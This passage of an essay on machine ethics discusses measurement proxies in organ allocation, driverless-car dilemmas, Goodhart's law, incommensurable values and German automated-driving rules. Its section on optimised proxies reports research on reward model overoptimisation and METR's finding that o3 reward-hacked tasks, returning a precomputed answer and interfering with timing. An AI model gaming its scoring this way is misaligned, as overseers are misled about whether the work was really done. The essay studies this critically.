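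New York's insurance and health departments responded in October 2019 by telling UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to show that it wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide that Obermeyer and several colleagues published in 2021, advises organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what their software predicts. A federal rule of 2024 gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This program used age and sex as inputs but not race, so a search for such inputs could easily have missed the racial gap. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover that gap.

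The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count probably understates illness in the same people as spending does. It is a better proxy than spending, but a hospital would still have to check it against other evidence, such as blood tests from people who don't usually come in.

### Five years in place of a lifetime

In the United Kingdom, a proxy helps decide who gets a liver. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, has ranked most adults who could receive a liver from a donor with brain death by a Transplant Benefit Score:

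score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The UK scheme for offering donated livers was meant to increase the years of life gained from them and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Its calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who include the scheme's designers, report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the list fell in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplants didn't worsen.

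The difficulty is the five-year limit. Here are invented figures for two patients who could receive the same liver:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with and without the liver | 4.6 and 3.0 | 4.3 and 2.2 |
| Score | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Years lived in total, with and without the liver | 35 and 4 | 14 and 3 |
| Total gain | 31 | 11 |

The score counts at most five years of gain for any patient, however long the liver would last, so the older patient gets the liver even though the younger one would gain nearly three times as many years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts survival five years after a first planned adult transplant at 83 per cent, so most recipients are still alive when the score stops counting.

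PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. It also cites a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, who found that some older patients had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease, even when the older patients weren't ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list.

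Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the score did not cause the whole difference. Extending the time limit would also involve a moral choice, because it would favour the young, as counting QALYs does, and people disagree about whether that is fair. But it is hard to find a moral view that supports the five-year version. Someone who wanted to maximise years of life would count all of them, and someone who thought age irrelevant would try to keep it from affecting the score. The score instead gave older patients an advantage that came from a shortage of data.

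The score also counts only survival. One patient in the joint statement had itching so severe that she could hardly sleep or work, and another, who received a liver at 27, had secretly planned to end their life. Neither fact would affect the score unless it changed the patient's chance of dying.

Keeping the score up to date has been difficult. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme – Updating the Estimates* says that unexpected results led the statisticians to examine their choice of baseline year, the year of joining the list against which they compared other years. In spring 2021 the advisory group agreed to use the most recent group of years as the baseline instead of the earliest year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that new estimates took effect in October 2022, and that in May 2023 the organisation set the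 factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero.

A broader review began after patients and doctors complained. Its draft recommendations of September 2025 proposed a score based on need that would include measures of quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. They also proposed a way to appeal and a tool that lets people calculate scores. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) welcomed these proposals but called it deeply concerning that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would begin.

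A score based on need would be closer to maximin, since it gives priority to the person who will fare worst without a new liver. It would also need checks, because a patient who is about to die may gain little from a transplant. This is one reason the current scheme subtracts estimated survival without a transplant from estimated survival with one.

Public pressure can change an allocation rule faster than a review can. Until December 2026, children who needed a heart came behind adults when the donor was 16 or older, and they waited five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant agreed to give them much higher priority within a week, after doctors and families objected. This correction depended on people who could get attention. A patient with a rare disease and no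 campaign behind her needs a way to appeal that doesn't depend on public pressure.

### The helmeted motorcyclist

In the liver scheme, the proxy gave some people the wrong priority because it left out most of their future. Even an accurate proxy can seem unfair. A driverless car might have to hit one of two motorcyclists. If hit, the rider without a helmet would have a 50 per cent chance of dying, and the rider with a helmet would have a 35 per cent chance. Leben's rule protects the rider with the worse chance of surviving, so the car hits the one with the helmet. A rule that minimised expected deaths would do the same.

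Jesse Kirkpatrick objected in *Slate* in 2016 that this penalises people for being responsible, and that he might leave his own helmet at home if he knew cars worked this way. He cited official figures that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent.

Leben calls the worry about giving riders an incentive not to wear helmets silly, because ordinary crashes are far more common than crashes in which a car chooses its victim. The arithmetic supports him. If 60 of every 100,000 riders would die each year without helmets, and helmets prevent 30 per cent of those deaths, they save 18 lives. To cancel that benefit, driverless cars would have to kill at least 18 helmeted riders per 100,000 each year because they were wearing helmets, almost half as many as the 42 who would still die in all other crashes.

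His reply covers people who might give up protection, but not people who might hide it. A helmet painted to look like hair would protect the rider in an ordinary crash and make a driverless car less likely to choose to hit her. The disguise would cost very little, so even a tiny risk of being chosen might be enough to create a market for it. If many riders bought one, the car's estimates would become less accurate, and riders with plain helmets would bear the consequences.

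On fairness, Leben answers that the car doesn't punish or target anybody, since it has no intention of harming the rider with the helmet and only chooses the option with the higher minimum chance of survival. He adds that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its judgement is fair by definition.

Neither answer is enough. Nobody designed the hospital program to disadvantage Black patients, but those patients still had a good complaint. The appeal to the original position assumes that people behind the veil would let a person's precautions count against her, which Kirkpatrick disputes. People behind the veil know general facts about human behaviour, so they could instead choose a rule that treats every motorcyclist as if she were wearing a helmet. The two riders would then tie, and the car would choose at random.

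That rule would lead to more deaths. In 100 such collisions, always hitting the helmeted rider kills 35 people on average, and choosing at random kills 42 or 43. But such collisions are rare, as Leben himself points out, so there would be very few extra deaths across a whole country. Accepting them seems better than having a rule that puts people in more danger because they were careful. The adjustment shouldn't extend to all forms of protection. A helmet protects its wearer without putting anyone else at risk, but a heavy SUV already endangers cyclists, and a car that ignored the difference between a cyclist and the SUV's driver would hit the cyclist more often.

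The measurement in the helmet case is accurate, since the helmeted rider does have the better chance. A proxy could therefore pass all four tests and still be used in a rule that treats someone unfairly.

### Goodhart's law

The painted helmet is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. Central banks had found a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money in circulation, but the link became unreliable when they tried to use it. People now apply the law to any measure that becomes less useful because someone is trying to improve their score on it.

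David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the highest scores usually include some luck. If a hospital picks the surgeon with the best survival record out of fifty, her later results will probably be less impressive.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. Most people benefit from walking more, but a care robot shouldn't make a frail patient walk 20 miles.
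- Causal: the measure goes with the good without producing it. Sick patients cost more, but a hospital can't cure them by spending less.
- Adversarial: people alter the measure for their own purposes, as with the painted helmet.

An example shows why stronger optimisation makes things worse. A care robot looks after a woman who sometimes falls. Its designer tells it to prevent as many falls as possible, as a proxy for her health and mobility. In the table, one unit of true gain equals the benefit of preventing one fall.

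| Action | Falls prevented in a year | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove loose rugs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fit handrails and night lights | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Practise walking every day | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Keep her in a chair all day | 6 | −8 | +14 |

A robot that considers only the first three actions fits the handrails, which helps her but isn't the best choice. A more capable robot also considers the chair and picks it because it prevents the most falls, even though the measure is more wrong for the chair than for any of the other three actions.

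Adding mobility to the score solves the problem here, but Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that it can return whenever a score omits something people value. If everything people value competes for the same resources, a machine that keeps raising the score will eventually take resources from whatever the score omits. Leben's list omits friendship, so a robot could sacrifice a resident's friendships for ever smaller gains in her safety.

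Leben's decision rule is especially sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose 100 people would each lose 5 units under one action, and the engine's estimate for each person has a typical error of 2 units. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest estimated loss will be about 10, because the engine will almost always badly overestimate somebody's loss. If one person would lose 8 units under another action, the engine will usually choose that action, although the rule would favour the first if the losses were known exactly. This error affects a utilitarian total much less, since overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. A designer who knows how large the errors are can correct for it by pulling extreme estimates towards the average.

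### Experiments with optimised proxies

Researchers can study Goodhart's law directly in machine learning because they can control how hard a program optimises. Companies often train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the large model. As the selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall.

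One of their methods is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The true score approximately follows this curve:

true gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write, and a and b depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the best of 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.83, the best of about 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 20,000 gives 0.76. A designer would do better to stop at about 150, even though the proxy's scores keep rising. The experiments used a model as the true standard, so they don't show how quickly real human approval would fall.

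*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) showed that stronger optimisation of a proxy continues to help if very large errors in the proxy are rare enough and unrelated to the real good. If such errors are more common, a program can find them and reach extremely high scores with no real improvement.

Capable programs do find ways to score well on a proxy without doing the intended task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks and under 1 per cent at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose largely because the model could see the full scoring code in the first set. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned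 it, and interfered with the timing.

This complicates the test that people should be able to see and correct their figures. If NHS Blood and Transplant publishes a calculator, patients can discover mistakes, but a clinic could also learn which recorded facts raise a patient's score. The sensible response is to publish the formula, use laboratory results as inputs where possible, and audit the other inputs. Keeping the formula secret would prevent some manipulation, but patients would then be unable to find errors like the five-year limit.

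### Similar cases, large harms and close trade-offs

A proxy is most reliable for ranking similar cases, because much of the error is shared and cancels out. Suppose a car estimates two pedestrians' survival chances as 0.40 and 0.44, each with a typical error of 0.03. If the errors are unrelated, the estimated order has about an 83 per cent chance of being correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the crash database exaggerates the danger for everyone at that speed, the chance is above 99 per cent. Similarly, spending probably ranked White patients against each other much better than it ranked them against Black patients.

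Proxies can also rule out large harms. A robot doesn't need an accurate h-value to avoid driving into a crowd, just as a passer-by doesn't need an accurate value for a child's life to know that saving the child matters more than keeping their shoes dry. The designer should set a separate, cautious limit for each kind of loss, since a limit on the risk of death won't exclude a chemical that only blinds people. A limit on how long a robot may confine someone would stop it from keeping a person in a chair, however many falls that prevented. These limits don't help the robot choose when every available action breaks one, and a robot that searches a wide range of actions may find harmful ones that no limit covers.

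A proxy is least reliable in close trade-offs. If the two survival chances in the example were 0.400 and 0.401, the estimated order would be correct about 51 per cent of the time with unrelated errors and 53 per cent with the shared ones, which is little better than chance. It would be better for the car to treat chances within 0.03 of each other as equal, so that the number of people in danger can affect the leximin ranking.

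If minimums within 0.03 of each other count as tied, 0.40 ties with 0.42 and 0.42 ties with 0.44, but 0.40 doesn't tie with 0.44. An engine that compares actions in pairs could therefore reach different answers depending on the order of comparison. It should first find the action with the best minimum, then keep every action whose minimum is within 0.03 of that one.

When a close trade-off involves two different goods, the uncertainty is much greater. Better sensors wouldn't show whether a car should use the 2010 or the 2013 disability weight for paralysis. If the choice between one person's paralysis and another's risk of death depends on which weight the car uses, the proxy isn't enough to decide it. Somebody has to decide beforehand which loss the car should prevent, and defend that decision to the people who might suffer the other loss.

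## Whether a machine could choose without such numbers

Leben thinks a designer can't defend a choice between one person's paralysis and another's risk of death without putting numbers on these harms. In *Ethics engines*, the chapter of his book that sets out the procedure, he writes that if we can't measure primary goods, there is "absolutely no way for machines to make moral decisions", and that humans couldn't make them either.

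### Leben's argument for measurement

Leben gives the argument in one sentence. It seems to need three premises:

1. To decide morally between actions, an agent has to compare their outcomes.
2. To compare outcomes, the agent needs a ranking of all possible outcomes.
3. To rank all outcomes, the agent has to measure them.

If moral decisions require measuring primary goods, then primary goods must be measurable, because people do make moral decisions. This is encouraging for a designer, who only has to find out how to measure them.

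A comparison shows which of two outcomes is better, a ranking puts every outcome in a single order, and a measurement shows how much better one outcome is than another. Leben moves from ranking to measuring when he says that if we can rank outcomes by probability of survival, the probabilities can serve as numerical values. This is harmless for survival because the ranking came from numbers, but outcomes may have an order in terms of opportunity without any underlying numbers.

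The third premise is false. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness without measuring how much harder one is than another. Similarly, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out in her *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incommensurable values that one action can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

Leben could reply that anyone with a ranking can number the outcomes from worst to best, but his engine couldn't meaningfully subtract those numbers. If goods vary continuously, it may be impossible to number the outcomes this way, even with a complete ranking. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by health and uses opportunity only to break ties. A single number for each outcome could preserve this ranking only if each level of health had its own stretch of numbers, with room for all the levels of opportunity, and no two stretches overlapped. Every stretch contains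 at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of health. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such numbers exist.

Leben himself uses a strict priority of this sort. His engine counts the primary goods of animals only when no human stands to lose any, so it needs no number for how many injured dogs are as bad as one bruised person.

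The second premise confuses making one decision with being able to make all of them. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond doesn't need to know how a lost hand compares with a lost career. *Incommensurable Values* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calling the project of ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Leben's claim is more plausible if he means only machines, since a designer has to write instructions for cases nobody has foreseen. But those instructions can include what to do when the ranking gives no answer.

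The first premise is the most plausible. Chang imagines a judge who has to award first prize in a piano competition to Anastice or Beatrice. If the judge picks Anastice because she played his favourite Chopin, Beatrice has a good complaint, because only a comparison of their musical talent could justify the choice. Anderson thinks some choices are different. If someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson thinks she should ask what she owes to each of them, without comparing their value. This may be right about mothers and friends, but it doesn't help a care robot that owes the same duties to two residents and can prevent injury to only one of them.

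Leben's procedure is hard to reconcile with a need for measurement. He recommends maximin across the goods because he thinks no coefficient relates them, so he must believe that a machine can decide between health and opportunity without such a coefficient.

### Options that resist ranking

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options can't be ranked against each other. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one.

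The same pattern can occur with health and opportunity. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness can choose between two treatments. Treatment A would leave her almost free of pain but attached to a machine at home three days a week. Treatment B would leave her in moderate pain on most days but free to work and travel. She knows what both are like and can't say that either is better.

If the treatments were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than B, just as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales. Now suppose a new version of the machine, A+, spares her one headache a month. She would certainly choose A+ over A, but the headache probably wouldn't settle the choice between A+ and B. This is the small-improvement argument:

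- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- Therefore A and B are not equally good.

An engine therefore can't record the two treatments as a tie. If it recorded both A and A+ as equal to B, A and A+ would have to be equal, which is false. It needs a separate entry for pairs it can't rank.

A range of weights can represent such pairs. Suppose treatment A scores 0.8 for health and 0.5 for opportunity, and treatment B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the two goods have equal weight, both treatments total 0.65, and raising A's health score to 0.82 puts it ahead. But suppose any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.6 is defensible. The improved treatment, A+, then scores higher than A at every weight, but at a health weight of 0.4 it still scores lower than B, 0.63 to 0.68. Its health score would have to exceed 0.95 for it to score higher than B at every weight.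 This fits Grant's claim in *Judging Without Scales* (2014), a thesis about how courts reason, that even a large improvement may not make an option the only correct one.

Some philosophers deny that any options here are unrankable. Donald Regan holds that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, so the woman just doesn't know which is true. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, like "bald", so the middle cases have no definite answer. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff argues that we are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on the conception of morality we want to embrace.

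Ignorance is the first explanation for a designer to check, because it can be remedied. The woman may find out that one treatment is better by trying each for a month. If she doesn't, the machine faces the same problem whether Raz or Broome is right.

### Chang's fourth relation

Chang accepts that neither treatment need be better and that the two need not be equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, in which two options are "on a par". She would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she adds that these aren't cases in which one of the other three relations holds and we don't know which.

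Chang uses a series of small changes to argue that such options are comparable. A treatment that scores 0.2 for health and 0.5 for opportunity is worse than B on both counts, so the two are clearly comparable. Raising its health score to 0.8 in small steps turns it into treatment A. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, A is comparable with B.

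Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that the comparison requires a trade-off only once the health score passes 0.5. Below 0.5, B is better for both health and opportunity. Above it, the first treatment is better for health but worse for opportunity, and whether that trade-off is possible is what Raz and Chang disagree about. Chang replies that the chain should start from an option that is clearly worse but already requires a trade-off. Boot answers that if that option's advantage is trivial, we can ignore it without weighing it against anything.

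Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, thinks that Chang's main argument for parity depends on vagueness, like the ancient puzzle in which removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, a series of steps that each look harmless can lead from a clear case to a false conclusion. These objections weaken Chang's argument, but they don't show that parity is impossible.

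The dispute matters less for designing a machine than it does for philosophy. Chang holds that a justified choice requires a comparison, so the woman's choice could be justified if her options are on a par but not if they are incomparable. But as Boot points out, knowing that two options are on a par isn't enough to determine which to take. Raz thinks reason can only narrow the options to those that are eligible, and the chooser must then pick among them by an act of will. In later work, Chang thinks a person can create a reason for one option by committing herself to it. On either view the final choice depends on someone's will, and a robot choosing a treatment for the woman ought to follow hers.

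### Acting on an incomplete ranking

Economists distinguish two standards for a justified choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. If A and B are the only options and can't be ranked, both are maximal but neither is optimal. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the difference matters in practice because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In an extreme case, the driver of a skidding car has almost no time to compare the options.

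A procedure based on maximal choice first discards every option that is worse than some other option, then picks one of those that remain. Suppose the woman has five possible treatments:

| Treatment | Health | Opportunity | Total with a weight of 0.4 on health | Total with a weight of 0.6 on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: machine at home | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| B: moderate pain, free to travel | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
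| C: older version of the machine | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| D: permanent bed rest in hospital | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| E: milder pain, some travel | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

If the procedure only ranks the options on each good separately, it discards C, because A ranks higher on both goods. This step needs no weights, and it avoids the impossibility results for an index because it leaves difficult pairs unranked. But it can't discard permanent bed rest, because that option is best for health, though only by a tiny margin.

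Comparing options on every count also becomes much less useful as the number of counts grows. If two actions affect five people's health and opportunity, there are ten comparisons to make. If the figures were independent and random, one action or the other would be better on all ten in only 1 of 512 cases. Real figures are usually related, so the method would rank more pairs than this, but many would remain unranked.

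Using a range of weights rules out more options. Bed rest loses to A at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the procedure can reject it without an exact weight. A, B and E remain because each is best at some weight in the range (at 0.5, E wins by 0.66 to 0.65). This version needs a measurement of each good, and somebody has to defend the ends of the range, but that is much easier than defending a weight of exactly 0.5.

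The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different test, which accepts any option that is best on at least one relevant consideration. If the considerations are health and opportunity taken separately, the test accepts bed rest and B, and rejects the compromise E. That would be a bad way for a care robot to choose. If each weight in the range counts as a consideration instead, the test gives the more sensible list of A, B and E.

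The procedure then needs a way to pick from the list. If the woman is awake and competent, the robot should ask her. Asking her does more than Leben's consent step, which corrects the robot's estimate of her preferences, because here she may have no settled preference until she decides.

Drawing lots makes more sense when different people would bear the losses and there is no time to consult them. Leben's engine already chooses at random when two actions produce the same figures for different people, such as 8, 6 and 3 against 3, 8 and 6. Drawing lots between unranked actions would extend this to many more cases. It gives each person a chance of avoiding the loss, but it would be a poor method if the designer could have ranked the actions with a little more research.

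A default, such as leaving things as they are, takes less effort and is more predictable than drawing lots. Its main disadvantage is that it can favour the same people every time. If a maintenance robot always resolves unranked cases by keeping to its schedule, tenants who depend on the lift will lose out repeatedly, while drawing lots would spread the losses.

Repeated choices create another problem. Suppose the robot starts with A+, switches to B because B isn't worse, and later switches from B to the original A for the same reason. Each step looks acceptable, but the woman ends up with a worse treatment than she started with. A robot can avoid this by remembering earlier options and refusing any option worse than one it has given up. Most treatments also need time to work, which is another reason not to keep switching. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about careers, which rarely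 succeed without some commitment.

### Rules in place of scores

A designer could also use rules to limit the need for comparisons. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission to write rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, several of them about accidents.

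The first aim is to keep the car out of dilemmas, by driving defensively or by restricting it to roads it can handle. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. Like Leben's priority for humans over animals, this rule requires no exchange rate. The commission recognised that the rule could go wrong, because people might be hurt later if the car damaged a road tanker that then spilled its oil, or equipment that kept a city's power on. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

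The commission thought that no program could choose between one human life and another in a way that was ethically beyond question. It barred cars from distinguishing people by features such as age and from "offsetting" victims against one another, but it allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries. This allowance seems to contradict the ban on offsetting, because if a car may not sacrifice one person to save four, it is hard to see how its programmer may aim at fewer victims.

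The commission answers that the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in the interest of even the people it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a member of the commission contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked plane, where the people on board are already identifiable. Germany's constitutional court ruled out shooting down such planes in 2006.

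This argument resembles the reasoning behind the veil of ignorance, but it works only if the risk falls for everyone. Suppose one program cuts the yearly risk of death from 4 in 100,000 to 3 for both pedestrians and motorcyclists. Another cuts it to 1 for pedestrians but raises it to 5 for motorcyclists. The second program may save more lives, but adopting it was not in motorcyclists' interest, so the commission's argument doesn't justify it. To tell the two programs apart, a regulator needs good figures for each group's risk. The rules therefore still require numbers for the risks of injury and death, but not for what a leg or a career is worth.

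Strict priorities also have a drawback. The commission's explanation puts avoiding death ahead of avoiding injury. If a car applied this to every risk, it would paralyse someone to spare another person a one-in-a-million chance of death. To prevent this, a programmer has to decide how large a risk of death must be before the priority applies, and that threshold is in effect a weight.

The rules also don't resolve the case with one passenger in the car and four pedestrians. People who help create traffic risks may not sacrifice people who don't, which seems to favour the pedestrians. But the commission also refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves, which favours braking. It reached no consensus about saving the greater number when several people are already in danger, and recommended further study. The member in the Munich interview says the only option is to brake as effectively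 as possible. The car can follow that default without ranking the outcomes.

### Agreement without shared weights

The commission's disagreement is what we would expect if, as Rawls thought in his later work, reasonable people in a free society will continue to hold incompatible moral and religious views. Brändle and Schmidt (2021) apply this idea to driverless cars in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*. A democracy has to regulate the cars because they put people's lives and bodies at risk, but many citizens have no reason to accept a regulation based on utilitarianism alone or on Kant's ethics alone.

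Brändle and Schmidt position their proposal between the views of Johannes Himmelreich and Geoff Keeling. Himmelreich treats the design of self-driving cars as primarily a political problem that calls for compromise between people who disagree. Keeling, who also objects to Leben's use of survival chances, replies that citizens could agree on something immoral. Brändle and Schmidt want a moral justification that uses only commitments all reasonable citizens share.

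Their method first identifies those commitments, partly through surveys and other empirical research. They might include a right to mobility and a ban on imposing serious health risks on others, which conflict as soon as anyone drives. The next step is to adjust the commitments, any of which can be revised, until they fit together, and then to adopt the most plausible of the resulting systems. Brändle and Schmidt argue that a regulation chosen this way would be more stable than a compromise, which the losing side will try to undo as soon as it has the votes.

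This challenges Leben because it treats the original position as one more idea that citizens may or may not share. Brändle and Schmidt leave the original position out of their method partly for this reason. If many citizens reject the veil of ignorance, Leben can't justify the engine to them by describing what they would have chosen behind it.

The approach also suggests taking the range of weights from the views of reasonable citizens. If they put the weight on health anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, they can all agree that permanent bed rest is worse than the machine at home, even though they would never agree on a single weight. The incomplete ranking then contains only the judgements that everyone accepts. Its weakness is that citizens may agree on too little. If the range ran from 0.05 to 0.95, most decisions would have to be made by lottery or default. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that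 citizens can share a commitment and still give it different weights, and that the case for allowing driverless cars at all may partly depend on whether these problems have justified solutions.

### Numbers inferred from choices

Leben could reply that a machine without explicit numbers merely hides them. Suppose a car always brakes and never swerves. In the original case, each of the four pedestrians has a survival chance of 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.99 if it swerves, and the passenger has 0.99 or 0.01. Suppose we describe the car as maximising a weighted number of survivors, in which the passenger counts as 1 and each pedestrian counts as v. It will brake only if:

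4 × 0.05v + 0.99 > 4 × 0.99v + 0.01

This is true when v is below about 0.26, so the car behaves as if a pedestrian's survival mattered at most about a quarter as much as the passenger's. If it would also brake with a hundred pedestrians in its path, v has to be below about 0.01. The default seems to imply a value for a pedestrian's survival even if the programmer never thought about one.

This reply rests on a sound general point. If a machine ranks a finite list of options completely and consistently, and always picks the highest, we can give each option a number equal to how many others it beats. The machine will then behave as if it were maximising that number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method similarly derives numbers from consistent choices between gambles.

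But the point doesn't cover every sensible procedure. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to choose between treatments A and B, and between A+ and B, but always picks A+ over A. If a coin toss means that two options have equal value, A and A+ must both equal B, yet the machine prefers A+ to A. No single set of numbers describes these choices, although a range of weights does.

Even when one set of utilities fits a machine's choices, others usually fit too. A car following leximin would also brake in the original case, whether there are four pedestrians or a hundred, while giving everyone's survival the same value. From this case alone, nobody could tell whether a car undervalues pedestrians, protects the worst-off or never swerves. Further cases would help, since a car following leximin swerves when the passenger's 0.01 and the pedestrians' 0.05 are swapped, but they wouldn't show whether the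 car should act as it does.

Describing choices doesn't justify them. Suppose a hospital treats patients in alphabetical order. An economist could find utilities that fit its decisions perfectly, with Ms Adams's recovery worth more than Mr Young's. The figures would predict who gets the next bed, but they wouldn't give Mr Young a reason to accept waiting. If the hospital drew lots, it could tell him that he had the same chance as everyone else. That would be a reason even if nobody had put a value on his recovery.

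The reply also doesn't save Leben's argument. He needs measurement to come before the decision and provide grounds for it, but numbers inferred from a default come after someone has chosen that default for other reasons.

Such numbers are still worth calculating, because they can expose a default that its designer wouldn't want to defend. Suppose a care home's robot lets residents walk to the shops at a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal fall, but locks the garden because of a 1 in a million risk. If the residents enjoy the garden as much as the shops, the home can't defend both defaults as a reasonable balance between safety and freedom, and it can discover this without knowing how much safety or freedom is worth.
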